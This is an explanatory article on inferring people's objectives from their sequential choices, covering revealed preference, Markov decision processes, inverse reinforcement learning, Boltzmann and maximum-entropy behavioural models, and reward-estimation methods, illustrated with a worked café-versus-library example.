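# Inferring human objectives from observed actions in sequential decisions

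## What it means to infer objectives from actions

Inferring objectives from actions means working out what a person wants from a record of what they did. Economists have studied the problem since the 1930s under the name of revealed preference, starting with shoppers who buy goods at known prices. Econometricians and computer scientists later took up a harder case, in which a person makes many choices over time and each choice changes what they can do next. Econometricians call their methods dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists call theirs inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The two fields began separately, but Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that they have arrived at much the same mathematics. In both, an observer watches someone act. The observer may be a researcher with a data set or a machine that has to decide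 how to help.

### Revealed preference

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that a shopper's purchases reveal their preferences among the things they could have bought. If someone buys bundle x when bundle y costs no more, the purchase reveals a preference for x over y. This rule alone is untestable, because any purchase can be explained as a preference for whatever was bought. Samuelson made it testable by adding a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that if one purchase reveals a preference for x over y, no other purchase may reveal a preference for y over x.

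Bundle x is four coffees and one loaf of bread, and bundle y is one coffee and four loaves. In the first week a coffee costs 2 and a loaf costs 1, so x costs 9 and y costs 6. The person buys x but could have afforded y. In the second week the prices swap, so x costs 6 and y costs 9. If the person now buys y, the two choices violate the axiom, because no fixed ranking puts each bundle above the other.

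Suppose instead that in the second week a coffee costs 3, a loaf costs 1, and the person has 7 to spend. Bundle y then costs 7 and bundle x costs 13. Buying y no longer conflicts with the first week's purchase, because the person could not afford x. A purchase gives information only about the options that the person could have afforded but did not buy.

*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) recounts how later economists strengthened the test. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 also rules out longer cycles, such as choosing x over y, y over z and z over x. Samuelson and Houthakker assumed an observer who knows what the shopper would buy at every price. Sydney Afriat dropped that assumption in 1967 and worked with a finite list of prices and purchases. He proved that some utility function (a number for each bundle, higher for bundles the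 shopper likes better) accounts for the whole list exactly when the purchases pass a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's test.

Afriat's theorem establishes when a utility function can fit a person's purchases, but it doesn't single one out. If any sensible utility function fits, then so does one that is continuous, increasing and concave, so no list of purchases from ordinary budgets could refute those properties. Any other utility values that keep the bundles in the same order describe the ranking equally well, so the observer learns that the person likes x more than y, but not how much more.

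### When choices come in sequence

A shopper gets the goods immediately, but many other choices bring results later, or only if further choices follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences contrasts choosing between two pieces of candy with choosing a course of higher education. Liking one candy more than the other may explain the choice of candy. The choice of education depends on what the person believes it will bring about and how much they value those results.

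A small example shows how this affects the observer's task. A person stands at a fork in a path, with a café one step away in one direction and a library two steps away in the other. The effort of each step subtracts 1 from the value the person gets, and nobody turns back after setting off. The observer knows the map and the effort of walking but not the person's tastes, and starts by treating two hypotheses as equally likely. Under hypothesis L, the library is worth 3 to the person and the café 1. Under hypothesis C, these values are reversed.

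| Hypothesis | Worth of café | Worth of library | Net value of going to the café | Net value of going to the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

Suppose the person takes one step towards the library. Under either hypothesis, that step lowers the person's payoff by 1 and gains nothing yet. An observer who applied Samuelson's rule to the step alone would have to conclude that the person enjoys effort. The step makes sense only as the start of a plan that ends at the library, so the observer has to compare the values of whole plans, which are 1 against 0 under L and −1 against 2 under C.

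Beliefs matter for the same reason. If L is true but the person wrongly thinks the library is shut, they expect a loss of 2 from walking there and 0 from going to the café, so they go for coffee. An observer who assumes the person is well informed will treat this as evidence for C. The person acted sensibly given their belief, but the observer was wrong about what they believed.

### The formal model

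Both fields describe such situations with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with five parts:

- a set of states S, the situations the person can be in;
- a set of actions A;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function r(s, a), a number for how much the person wants each action in each state, with costs as negative numbers;
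- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the weight on reward that arrives one step later.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the person got there. Discounting compounds, so a reward t steps away counts γ^t times its size. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 7.29. (Econometricians usually write β for the discount factor.)

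A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. It is the person's way of behaving, and it is what an observer can hope to see. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the person can expect from there on:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The Q-value does the same for a single action. It is the total reward to expect from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards:

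Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

If a person acts as well as possible from s′ onward, V(s′) is the largest Q-value available in s′. The equation then defines each Q-value in terms of the Q-values one step later, which makes it a form of the Bellman equation. For γ below 1, it has exactly one solution. A computer can find this solution by starting from any guess and applying the equation repeatedly, because each round multiplies the error by at most γ.

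We can set γ = 1 because every walk ends within two steps. Assuming L, the last step to the library from the halfway point has a Q-value of −1 + 3 = 2. At the fork, setting off for the library therefore has a Q-value of −1 + 2 = 1, and setting off for the café has a Q-value of −1 + 1 = 0.

For a discount factor γ, the library's Q-value is −1 + 2γ, which is less than the café's Q-value of 0 when γ is below 0.5. A person who discounts the future this heavily goes to the café even if they like the library more. So the observer must know or assume how the person weighs the future before treating a walk to the café as evidence of what they like.

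### The inverse problem

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem of finding the reward function from the behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, made the problem precise and offered the first methods for solving it. They assume that the observer knows every part of the MDP except the reward function r, and that the person acts optimally. The observer then looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour is the best available.

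Ng and Russell considered two kinds of evidence. In the easier case, the observer knows the person's entire policy, including what the person would do in states that never came up. In the more realistic case, the observer has only a finite set of trajectories, which are records of the states a person passed through and the actions they took there. Ng and Russell had two uses in mind, teaching a machine a skill by example and finding out what a natural system is optimising. They also faced the difficulty that many reward functions usually make the same policy optimal.

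A perfectly optimal person at the fork always heads for the library under L and the café under C, so an observer who starts at even odds is certain after one step. Recorded behaviour is rarely this consistent. The same person does one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday in what looks like the same situation, whereas an optimal policy almost always prescribes one action per state.

Econometricians usually explain the variation by assuming that the person sees something the observer does not, such as rain on the library path. Many IRL researchers instead assume that people choose with some randomness and favour actions with higher Q-values. Both are assumptions about how what a person wants leads to what they do, which Skalse and Abate (2024) call a behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Every method needs such a model, because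 an action is evidence of what a person wants only if the observer specifies how likely that action would be under each candidate reward function.

### Copying people, and asking them

Copying recorded behaviour is simpler than inferring the objective behind it. In behavioural cloning, the plainest form of imitation learning, a program learns from pairs of states and actions which action usually goes with which state. This doesn't require assuming that the actions were good or modelling their purpose.

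The difference shows when circumstances change. Suppose the person has gone to the library every day, and then a detour makes it four steps away instead of two. A cloned policy still predicts the library. An observer who has inferred L calculates that the library is now worth 3 − 4 = −1 and the café still 0, so the observer predicts that the person will go to the café for the first time.

Economists want preferences for the same reason. Rawat and Rust use the example of Denmark, which has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has changed them so little that past data are almost no help in predicting the effects of a tax cut. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues inferred car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other tax rates. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel could leave most Danes better off, raise more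 revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL. It used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters for how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Copying and inferring overlap, since some engineers infer a reward function only to improve imitation. Skalse and Abate point out that the standard of success is then different. If the machine behaves well, it hardly matters to these engineers whether the inferred reward is what the person really cares about, though this is exactly what someone studying the person's preferences wants to know. Good predictions in familiar conditions are therefore weak evidence that an inferred reward function is the true one.

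People leave a lot out when asked what they want, which is one reason to infer their objectives from their actions. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that anyone asked what a self-driving car should do would answer "collision avoidance". But a car designed to do little else drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh has often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a windblown plastic bag. Riders also have preferences about smoothness and speed that few would think to list but that show in how they drive.

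Asking people about their preferences is still useful, especially when there is no choice to observe. For example, people have preferences about which lottery prize they win, but they don't get to choose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to interpret their answers, either as reports from someone with privileged access to their own mind or as verbal behaviour. On the second interpretation, asking is a special case of observing, so the observer also needs a behavioural model of speech that covers when people answer carelessly, politely or wrongly.

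### Why the inference matters for AI

Engineers usually build an AI system by writing down an objective and having the system pursue it. Russell argues that nobody can write down everything that matters with the right weights, and that a capable machine will pursue the incomplete version anyway. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he instead proposed three principles for beneficial machines. The machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are. The third principle is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior."

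Uncertainty about a person's objective changes little unless the machine can still get evidence that might change its decision. If it had to take the person at the fork somewhere without learning more, it could average each destination's reward over its two hypotheses. The café would average 1 and the library 0, so the machine would head for the café, as it would if someone had programmed it to. Under Russell's third principle, the evidence comes from what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning, or another method that does the same job, is then how the machine learns its objective, rather than just a convenience for engineers who find reward functions hard to write.

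Much therefore depends on the inference. Russell told Quanta Magazine that he had two large worries: human behaviour is so far from rational that the underlying preferences may be very hard to reconstruct, and preferences change. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have an error-free behavioural model, so they consider it pressing to know how errors in the model affect the inferred reward function. The problem may be manageable if a mostly accurate model of human choice gives a mostly accurate reward function, but it may be insurmountable in practice if a slight mistake in the model can produce a large mistake in the reward.

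## How objectives are assumed to produce actions

The assumption that people always act optimally fails on ordinary records of behavior. Suppose the person at the fork goes to the library on nine days and to the café on the tenth. If the person always acts optimally, the tenth day's choice has probability zero under hypothesis L (the library is worth 3 and the café 1), and each of the first nine choices has probability zero under hypothesis C (the values are reversed). The probability of the whole record is the product of the daily probabilities, so it is zero under both hypotheses. Even if L is true, the observer permanently rejects it after one slip.

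Adding more hypotheses doesn't fix the model, because the only reward functions consistent with the observed choices are those that make the two walks exactly equal in value, such as a library worth 3 and a café worth 2. The observer would have to conclude that a person who chose the library nine times out of ten doesn't care which walk they take.

In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) recorded five 100-step flights of a simulated helicopter, flown by a hovering controller with random noise added to its actions. An earlier method, which looks for costs that make the demonstrated flight the best one possible, led to poor controllers because no cost function made flights like these optimal. Their own model allowed for imperfect choices, and the controller they built from it did at least as well as the noisy flights under the true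 costs, and often better.

### The Boltzmann formula

A more forgiving model gives every action some probability and makes worse actions less likely. The usual choice is the Boltzmann formula, which economists call the multinomial logit and computer scientists call the softmax:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), summed over the actions a′ available in s.

The sum only makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two actions a and b:

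P(a | s) / P(b | s) = exp(β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]).

The probability of each action depends on the Q-values only through their differences. With two actions and β = 1, a person takes the worse one 27 percent of the time if its Q-value is 1 lower, and 5 percent of the time if it is 3 lower.

The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 every exponential equals 1, so all actions are equally likely whatever their Q-values. As β goes to infinity, the probability of choosing a best action approaches 1, as for the optimal person, with ties split evenly. Doubling every Q-value has the same effect as doubling β, so β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards. An observer who sets β = 1 and values the library at 3 is assuming how often the person will make a mistake of a given size.

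### What one choice at the fork reveals

Take β = 1. Under L the library has a Q-value of 1 and the café 0, and under C they have −1 and 2. The formula gives

- P(library | L) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73
- P(library | C) = e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e²) = 0.05

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior belief in each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what happened, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The observer starts at even odds. If the person goes to the library, belief in L rises from 0.50 to

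0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.94.

If the person goes to the café instead, that action has probability 0.95 under C and 0.27 under L, so belief in C rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.27) = 0.78.

The café visit is weaker evidence because the café is also nearer. Someone who prefers the library will still go to the café fairly often to save a step, whereas someone who prefers the café will hardly ever walk further to reach a place they like less. Moving the library while leaving the café one step away makes the effect plain:

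| Steps to the library | Overall chance of a library visit | Belief in L after a library visit | Belief in C after a café visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.58 |

A costly choice says more about what a person wants than a cheap one, but the observer sees it less often.

How much the observer learns from a choice also depends on β. A library visit raises the observer's belief in L to only 0.77 when β = 0.5, but to above 0.999 when β = 3. When β = 0, the observer learns nothing from any choice.

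The formula can handle the ten-day record that the optimal model could not. At β = 1, each library visit multiplies the odds in favour of L by about 15, and the café visit divides them by about 3.5. The final odds are roughly 14 billion to one, which is suspiciously high and results from what the formula assumes about why people's choices vary.

### Tastes that the observer cannot see

Many other formulas would also make bad actions rare. Econometricians justify this one with a model in which the person makes no mistakes. Daniel McFadden developed the model for single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987.

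Some models represent what only the person can see, such as rain on the library path, as a shock ε(a) added to Q(s, a), the value of action a in state s. The person takes the action with the largest total, Q(s, a) + ε(a).

To turn this rule into probabilities, McFadden and Rust assume that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel (type 1 extreme-value) distribution. With β = 1, the chance that a shock is below x is exp(−e^(−x)), apart from a constant shift that makes the average shock zero and affects no choice. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) gives a short proof of what follows. For a fixed state, S denotes the sum of e^Q(a′) over all the actions.

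1. The total for action a is below x with probability exp(−e^(Q(a) − x)). Differentiating gives the probability density at x, which is e^(Q(a) − x) exp(−e^(Q(a) − x)).
2. For a to win with a total of x, every other total must be below x. Multiplying by those probabilities gives e^(Q(a) − x) exp(−S e^(−x)).
3. Integrating over all x gives e^Q(a) / S, which is the Boltzmann formula.

The same assumption gives the value of being in a state. All the totals are below x with probability exp(−S e^(−x)), which is another Gumbel distribution, shifted up by log S. The best total is therefore log S on average. For a general β, the shocks shrink in proportion to 1/β, and the result is

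V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a)), summed over the actions a,

Replacing the largest Q-value in the ordinary Bellman equation for Q-values with this V gives the soft Bellman equation. V(s) is a "soft" maximum, which is at least the largest Q-value and exceeds it by at most log(number of actions)/β. As β goes to infinity, this gap shrinks to zero and the soft equation becomes the ordinary one. Kang proves that the soft equation, like the ordinary one, has exactly one solution, and that applying it repeatedly converges to that solution.

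Under L, the value of standing at the fork is log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31. This is higher than the value of going to the library every day, which is 1, because the person goes to the café on days when it suits them more.

The weak point is the assumed distribution of the shocks. Matějka and McKay remark in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015) that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why the shocks should follow this distribution. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that its appeal is computational, since other natural choices, such as normally distributed shocks, give no simple formula.

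The standard model also draws new, independent shocks at every step, but the reasons behind real choices last longer. A person with a sore knee may avoid the longer walk for a month, and an observer using this model would count thirty café visits as thirty separate pieces of evidence for C. The odds of 14 billion to one also depend on this independence. If the person needed a quiet desk to meet a deadline that fortnight, the nine library visits are closer to one piece of evidence than to nine.

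### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and his co-authors reached the same equations without assuming any shocks. They started from averages that the observer can measure from the record, such as how far the person walked and how often they ended up at the library. Many different policies would produce the same averages. For such cases, the physicist E. T. Jaynes had proposed in 1957 choosing the probability distribution that is as uncertain as the known facts allow. Entropy measures this uncertainty. For probabilities q(a) it is H(q) = −Σ q(a) log q(a), which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely.

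Ziebart and colleagues therefore look for the policy with the highest entropy among those that match the feature averages. The solution gives each measured feature a weight, and the weighted sum of the features acts as a reward function. The resulting policy is the Boltzmann formula with Q-values from the soft Bellman equation. Ziebart and colleagues also prove that if a forecaster is scored by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what the person did, no other policy scores better against the worst behaviour consistent with the averages. This argument concerns how to predict cautiously and assumes nothing about what goes on in the person's head.

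In maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, "causal" means that the entropy of each action depends only on what the person could know at that moment. An earlier version, introduced by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), used the entropy of whole paths. If each action has only one possible result, the two versions agree, and the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. They differ when results depend on chance. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe a choice between a long, safe route and a shortcut that sometimes ends badly. The simple path formula gives too much probability to the path on which the shortcut works, because its reward is high. This treats the outcome as if the person could choose it, so the modelled person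 takes too many risks.

One can also put the entropy inside the person's own objective, as a bonus for varying their actions. In a single state, the person would then choose probabilities q(a) to maximise

Σ q(a) Q(a) + (1/β) H(q).

Setting the derivative for each q(a) to zero gives Q(a) − (1/β)(log q(a) + 1) = η, where η is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So q(a) is proportional to exp(β Q(a)), which is the Boltzmann formula again. At the fork under L with β = 1, always choosing the library gives 1 in reward and 0 in entropy, for a total of 1. Choosing it 73 percent of the time gives 0.73 in reward and 0.58 in entropy, for a total of 1.31.

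Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour. Skalse and Abate interpret the entropy bonus more favourably, as a rough model of how people with limited abilities avoid plans that could easily fail. Their example is a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several connections, because missing a connection would outweigh the time saved.

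### One formula, different people

Kang proves that the shock model and the entropy-bonus model are equivalent. Given the same reward function and discount factor, and matching scales for the shocks and the bonus, they produce the same Q-values, policy and distribution of records. The models therefore cannot be distinguished using any amount of data on states and actions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that econometricians had arrived at the formula "from a completely different analysis".

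Which account is true makes no difference to prediction, but it can matter a great deal when helping someone. Suppose L is true and the person goes to the library 73 percent of the time. If unseen shocks explain the café visits, the café was the better choice on those days, and a machine that took the person to the library every day would lower their average payoff from 1.31 to 1. The entropy bonus gives the same figures, because it assumes the person values variety, which the machine would remove. But if the café visits are mistakes, the person now averages 0.73, and the same machine would raise this to 1. The record supports interfering and leaving the person alone equally well, so the observer needs some other basis for deciding.

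### When finding out takes effort

Matějka and McKay give a third justification, in which people do make bad choices, though sensible ones given what they know. A person doesn't know what each option is worth and has to make an effort to find out. They decide what to look into, learn something, and then pick the option that seems best. The model subtracts λ from the person's payoff for each unit of information, measured as the expected fall in the entropy of their beliefs. If the person learns by asking yes-or-no questions that each take the same effort, the total subtracted is proportional to the expected number of questions.

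It rarely pays to learn everything, so some errors remain. If the options are really worth v₁, v₂ and so on, the person's best strategy picks option i with probability

P(i) = pᵢ exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σ pⱼ exp(vⱼ/λ), summed over the options j.

Here pᵢ is how often the person would pick option i on average over all the cases they think possible. If the options look alike beforehand, the pᵢ are equal and cancel, leaving the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ. A high β now means that information takes little effort to get. Raising all the stakes has the same effect as lowering λ, because closer attention becomes worth the effort.

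The options at the fork don't look alike, because the café is visibly nearer. If a newcomer to the town thinks the payoffs under L and under C are equally likely, and λ = 1, Matějka and McKay's equations give an average library probability of 0.24. Even if L is true, the newcomer goes to the library only 46 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent under the plain formula. An observer who used the plain formula would mistake the newcomer's first impression for a taste for coffee. At the extreme, when information is too hard to obtain, the newcomer always goes to the café, which looks better in advance, whereas a person with β = 0 in the plain formula chooses each option half the time.

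This model also avoids an objection that the economist Gérard Debreu raised to the plain formula in 1960. Suppose the observer counts walking to the café on the left pavement and on the right pavement as two actions. Under L with β = 1, the probability of going to the library drops from 0.73 to e / (e + 2) = 0.58, although nothing has changed for the person. The observer's conclusions under the plain formula therefore depend on how they divide behaviour into actions. Matějka and McKay's person knows that the two pavements lead to the same place and ignores the duplicate.

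However, the theory covers only a single choice. Rawat and Rust point out that extending it to sequences would mean treating the person's changing beliefs as part of the state.

### The three standard models

Skalse and Abate find that most IRL algorithms rely on one of three behavioural models.

| Model | How the person chooses | How the person values later steps | What a worse-looking choice means |
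|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Always takes a best action | Expects to act optimally | It cannot happen |
| Boltzmann-rational | Boltzmann formula with ordinary Q-values | Expects to act optimally | A mistake |
| Maximal causal entropy | Boltzmann formula with soft Q-values | Allows for varied choices later | An unseen reason, or variety for its own sake |

Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are easy to confuse because they share a formula. A Boltzmann-rational person may make a mistake now but values each action as if they will make none later, while a person who maximises causal entropy takes the variation in their own later choices into account. The two models agree at the fork because the person makes only one choice.

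The two models give different probabilities when there is a second choice. If the library path splits halfway and leads to two reading rooms, each worth 3 under L, the best plan is worth as much as before, so the Boltzmann-rational person still heads for the library with probability 0.73. But the soft value of the halfway point rises from 2 to 2 + log 2 = 2.69, which raises the probability to 0.84 in the soft-value model. The shocks explain this increase, because the person can take whichever room appeals more that day. If the second room were worth nothing, the probability would be only 0.74. In the soft-value model, a route is more attractive if it leaves several good options open.

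The observer's conclusion also changes. If both rooms are worth 1 under C, an observer who sees the person set off for the library assigns L a probability of 0.90 under the causal-entropy model, and still 0.94 under the Boltzmann-rational model.

If the café is worth 2 instead, all three destinations have the same net value of 1, and the causal-entropy model gives each a probability of one third. The Boltzmann-rational model gives the café one half and each reading room one quarter, because it splits the probability equally at the fork and then divides the reading rooms' half between them. Rawat and Rust consider this a defect, since paths with fewer branches become more likely for reasons unrelated to reward. But one third is the better answer only if the rooms are really different. If they are two doors into the same room, the soft Q-value adds value for a choice that doesn't exist, and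 Debreu's objection applies again.

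## How a reward function is computed from recorded behaviour

A behavioural model gives the probability of each action given a reward function. An observer who has only the actions must search for a reward function that makes them likely. Most methods do this with two loops. The outer loop picks a candidate reward function, and the inner loop computes how a person with that reward function would behave. The outer loop then compares this predicted behaviour with the recorded actions and adjusts the candidate. Each pass through the inner loop solves a whole decision problem, which takes most of the computing time, so many later methods run it less often or with less computation.

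The ten-day record from the fork, with nine library visits and one café visit, is small enough to try several methods on. The observer knows that each step has a reward of −1 and must find the library's worth, ℓ, and the café's worth, c. Both β and γ are 1.

### Ng and Russell's linear programme

The simplest method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* takes the transition probabilities and the person's complete policy as input, and assumes that the policy is optimal. In every state, the action the person takes must then have a Q-value at least as high as any other action's. Because the policy is known, the observer can calculate how often the person will visit each state after each action, and every Q-value becomes a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition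 for a state s and an alternative action a as

(P₁(s) − Pₐ(s)) (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, and P₁(s) and Pₐ(s) are the probabilities of the next state under the person's action and the alternative. The inverse matrix gives the discounted number of future visits to each state under the person's policy. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) of these inequalities.

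A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the constraints, since it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added a preference among the solutions. Their method maximises the gap in expected value between the person's action and the next-best one, summed over the states, minus a penalty λ times the total size of the rewards. It also caps the size of each reward at a chosen maximum. The objective and constraints are linear, so standard software can solve the problem quickly in one run.

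If a person always goes to the library at the fork, the rewards must satisfy one inequality, ℓ − 2 ≥ c − 1. With a cap of 3 and λ = 0.5, the programme returns ℓ = 3 and c = −3. The −3 comes entirely from the instruction to widen the gap, and nothing in the person's behaviour suggests that they dislike the café that much. With λ = 2, the penalty outweighs the benefit of a wider gap, and the programme returns the smallest rewards that leave the two walks tied.

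The method also depends on accurate transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio show that if an observer estimates these from data, a reward function that fits the estimates may fail to make the policy optimal in the real environment. Their variant of the method avoids this with high probability once the number of samples reaches the order of n² log(nk), provided that some reward function makes the person's actions strictly better than the alternatives. If non-zero reward functions can at best make those actions tie with the alternatives, no finite number of samples is enough.

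### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set themselves an easier goal, which was to earn as much reward as the person without necessarily finding out what the reward is. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features φ, such as whether a car is in the right-hand lane. The feature counts of a policy are the discounted totals that it can expect to accumulate:

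μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ].

The value of the policy π is then w · μ(π), where w is the list of weights and μ(π) is the list of the policy's feature counts. If the machine's policy has the same feature counts as the person's, it earns the same reward whatever the weights are. If the two lists of counts are within a distance ε of each other, the rewards differ by at most ε for any weights of length 1 or less.

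The input is a set of trajectories, from which the observer averages the person's feature counts. The algorithm then goes round a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the person does better than every policy found so far, by the widest possible margin.
3. Stop if that margin is smaller than ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

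The output is a set of policies that the machine can mix. In the fork example there are only two, and the machine matches the record exactly by going to the library with probability 0.9. Abbeel and Ng prove that the numbers of rounds and demonstrations needed depend on the number of features, not the number of states.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried reward. It came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations, while programs that copied the expert's actions needed far more. Abbeel and Ng also built a motorway simulator, in which one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from careful driving to hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced each style, and the weights mostly made sense. Collisions, for example, had a weight of −0.08 in the careful style and +0.23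 in the style that aimed for crashes. However, the guarantee covers only the reward earned, and they say the algorithm need not recover the true reward function.

### A maximum-entropy step by hand

Maximum-entropy IRL picks out one of the many policies with the right feature counts and also returns weights for the features. The input is again a set of trajectories, a list of features and the transition probabilities. The observer looks for the weights that make the record most probable, which means climbing the logarithm of that probability. Its slope has a simple form, derived by Ziebart and colleagues:

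gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts.

If the person visited libraries more often than the current weights predict, the weight on libraries goes up.

Suppose the observer's first guess for the fork is ℓ = c = 2. One step then goes as follows.

1. The backward pass works out values from the end of each walk. The halfway point is worth −1 + 2 = 1, so setting off for the library has a Q-value of −1 + 1 = 0. Setting off for the café has a Q-value of −1 + 2 = 1.
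2. The Boltzmann formula turns these into probabilities of 0.27 for the library and 0.73 for the café.
3. The forward pass follows the person through the map with these probabilities and adds up the expected visits per day, which are 0.27 and 0.73.
4. The record has 0.9 library visits and 0.1 café visits per day. The gradient is 0.9 − 0.27 = 0.63 for ℓ and 0.1 − 0.73 = −0.63 for c.
5. With a step size of 1, the new guesses are ℓ = 2.63 and c = 1.37.

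The ten-day record is now about 475 times as probable as it was under the first guess. Later steps get smaller as the prediction approaches the record.

| Steps taken | ℓ | c | Predicted chance of the library | Gradient for ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 2.63 | 1.37 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 3.15 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Limit | 3.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0 |

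The record determines only the difference of 3.2 between ℓ and c. Starting from zero, the same procedure would end at 1.60 and −1.60.

The same backward and forward passes work on a road map with hundreds of thousands of junctions, without listing every possible route. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their model had over 300,000 road segments and 22 features describing road type, speed, lanes and turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403, given each trip's start and destination. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the route driven, a modest gain over the 72.4 percent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The predicted route matched at least 90 percent of the route driven on 53 percent of trips,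 against 43 percent for the fastest-route model.

### A distribution instead of one answer

Ten days are a small sample, and a single estimate of 3.2 doesn't show how uncertain it is. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) addresses this with a method that also takes a prior distribution over reward functions. It returns a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each reward function given the record. The calculation with hypotheses L and C applied the same method to only two candidates.

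Suppose ℓ and c can take any value, and the observer starts by treating every probability of going to the library, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After nine library visits in ten, the posterior puts 95 percent of its weight on values of ℓ − c between 1.35 and 4.75. This range includes the true difference under L, which is 2. The prior also helps if the person goes to the library on all ten days. The maximum-entropy procedure would then keep raising ℓ and lowering c forever, because no finite difference predicts the library with certainty.

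Larger problems have no such simple formula for the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with a Markov chain, which moves through the space of reward functions and spends more time in the probable regions. The likelihood of each proposed reward function depends on its Q-values, so the sampler has to solve the decision problem repeatedly. This takes a great deal of computation when the reward function has many parameters. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, limit the computation for neural networks by tracking uncertainty along only a few directions in the space of parameters. However, their data are people's comparisons of two trajectories rather than the actions people chose for themselves.

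Ramachandran and Amir also found a connection with the linear programme. As Rawat and Rust explain, Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward function under a prior belief that most rewards are near zero. The penalty λ represents this belief.

### The econometric estimators

John Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987) is the classic econometric application. Harold Zurcher, the maintenance manager at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, had to decide each month whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it. An old engine costs more to maintain and may fail on the road, while replacing it is a large immediate expense. Rust had ten years of monthly data on mileage and replacements for 104 buses. The model's state was the mileage since the last replacement, and the two actions were to keep the engine or replace it. Rust looked for the costs that made Zurcher's decisions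 most probable. With these costs, he could calculate how many engines Zurcher would replace at prices Zurcher had never faced.

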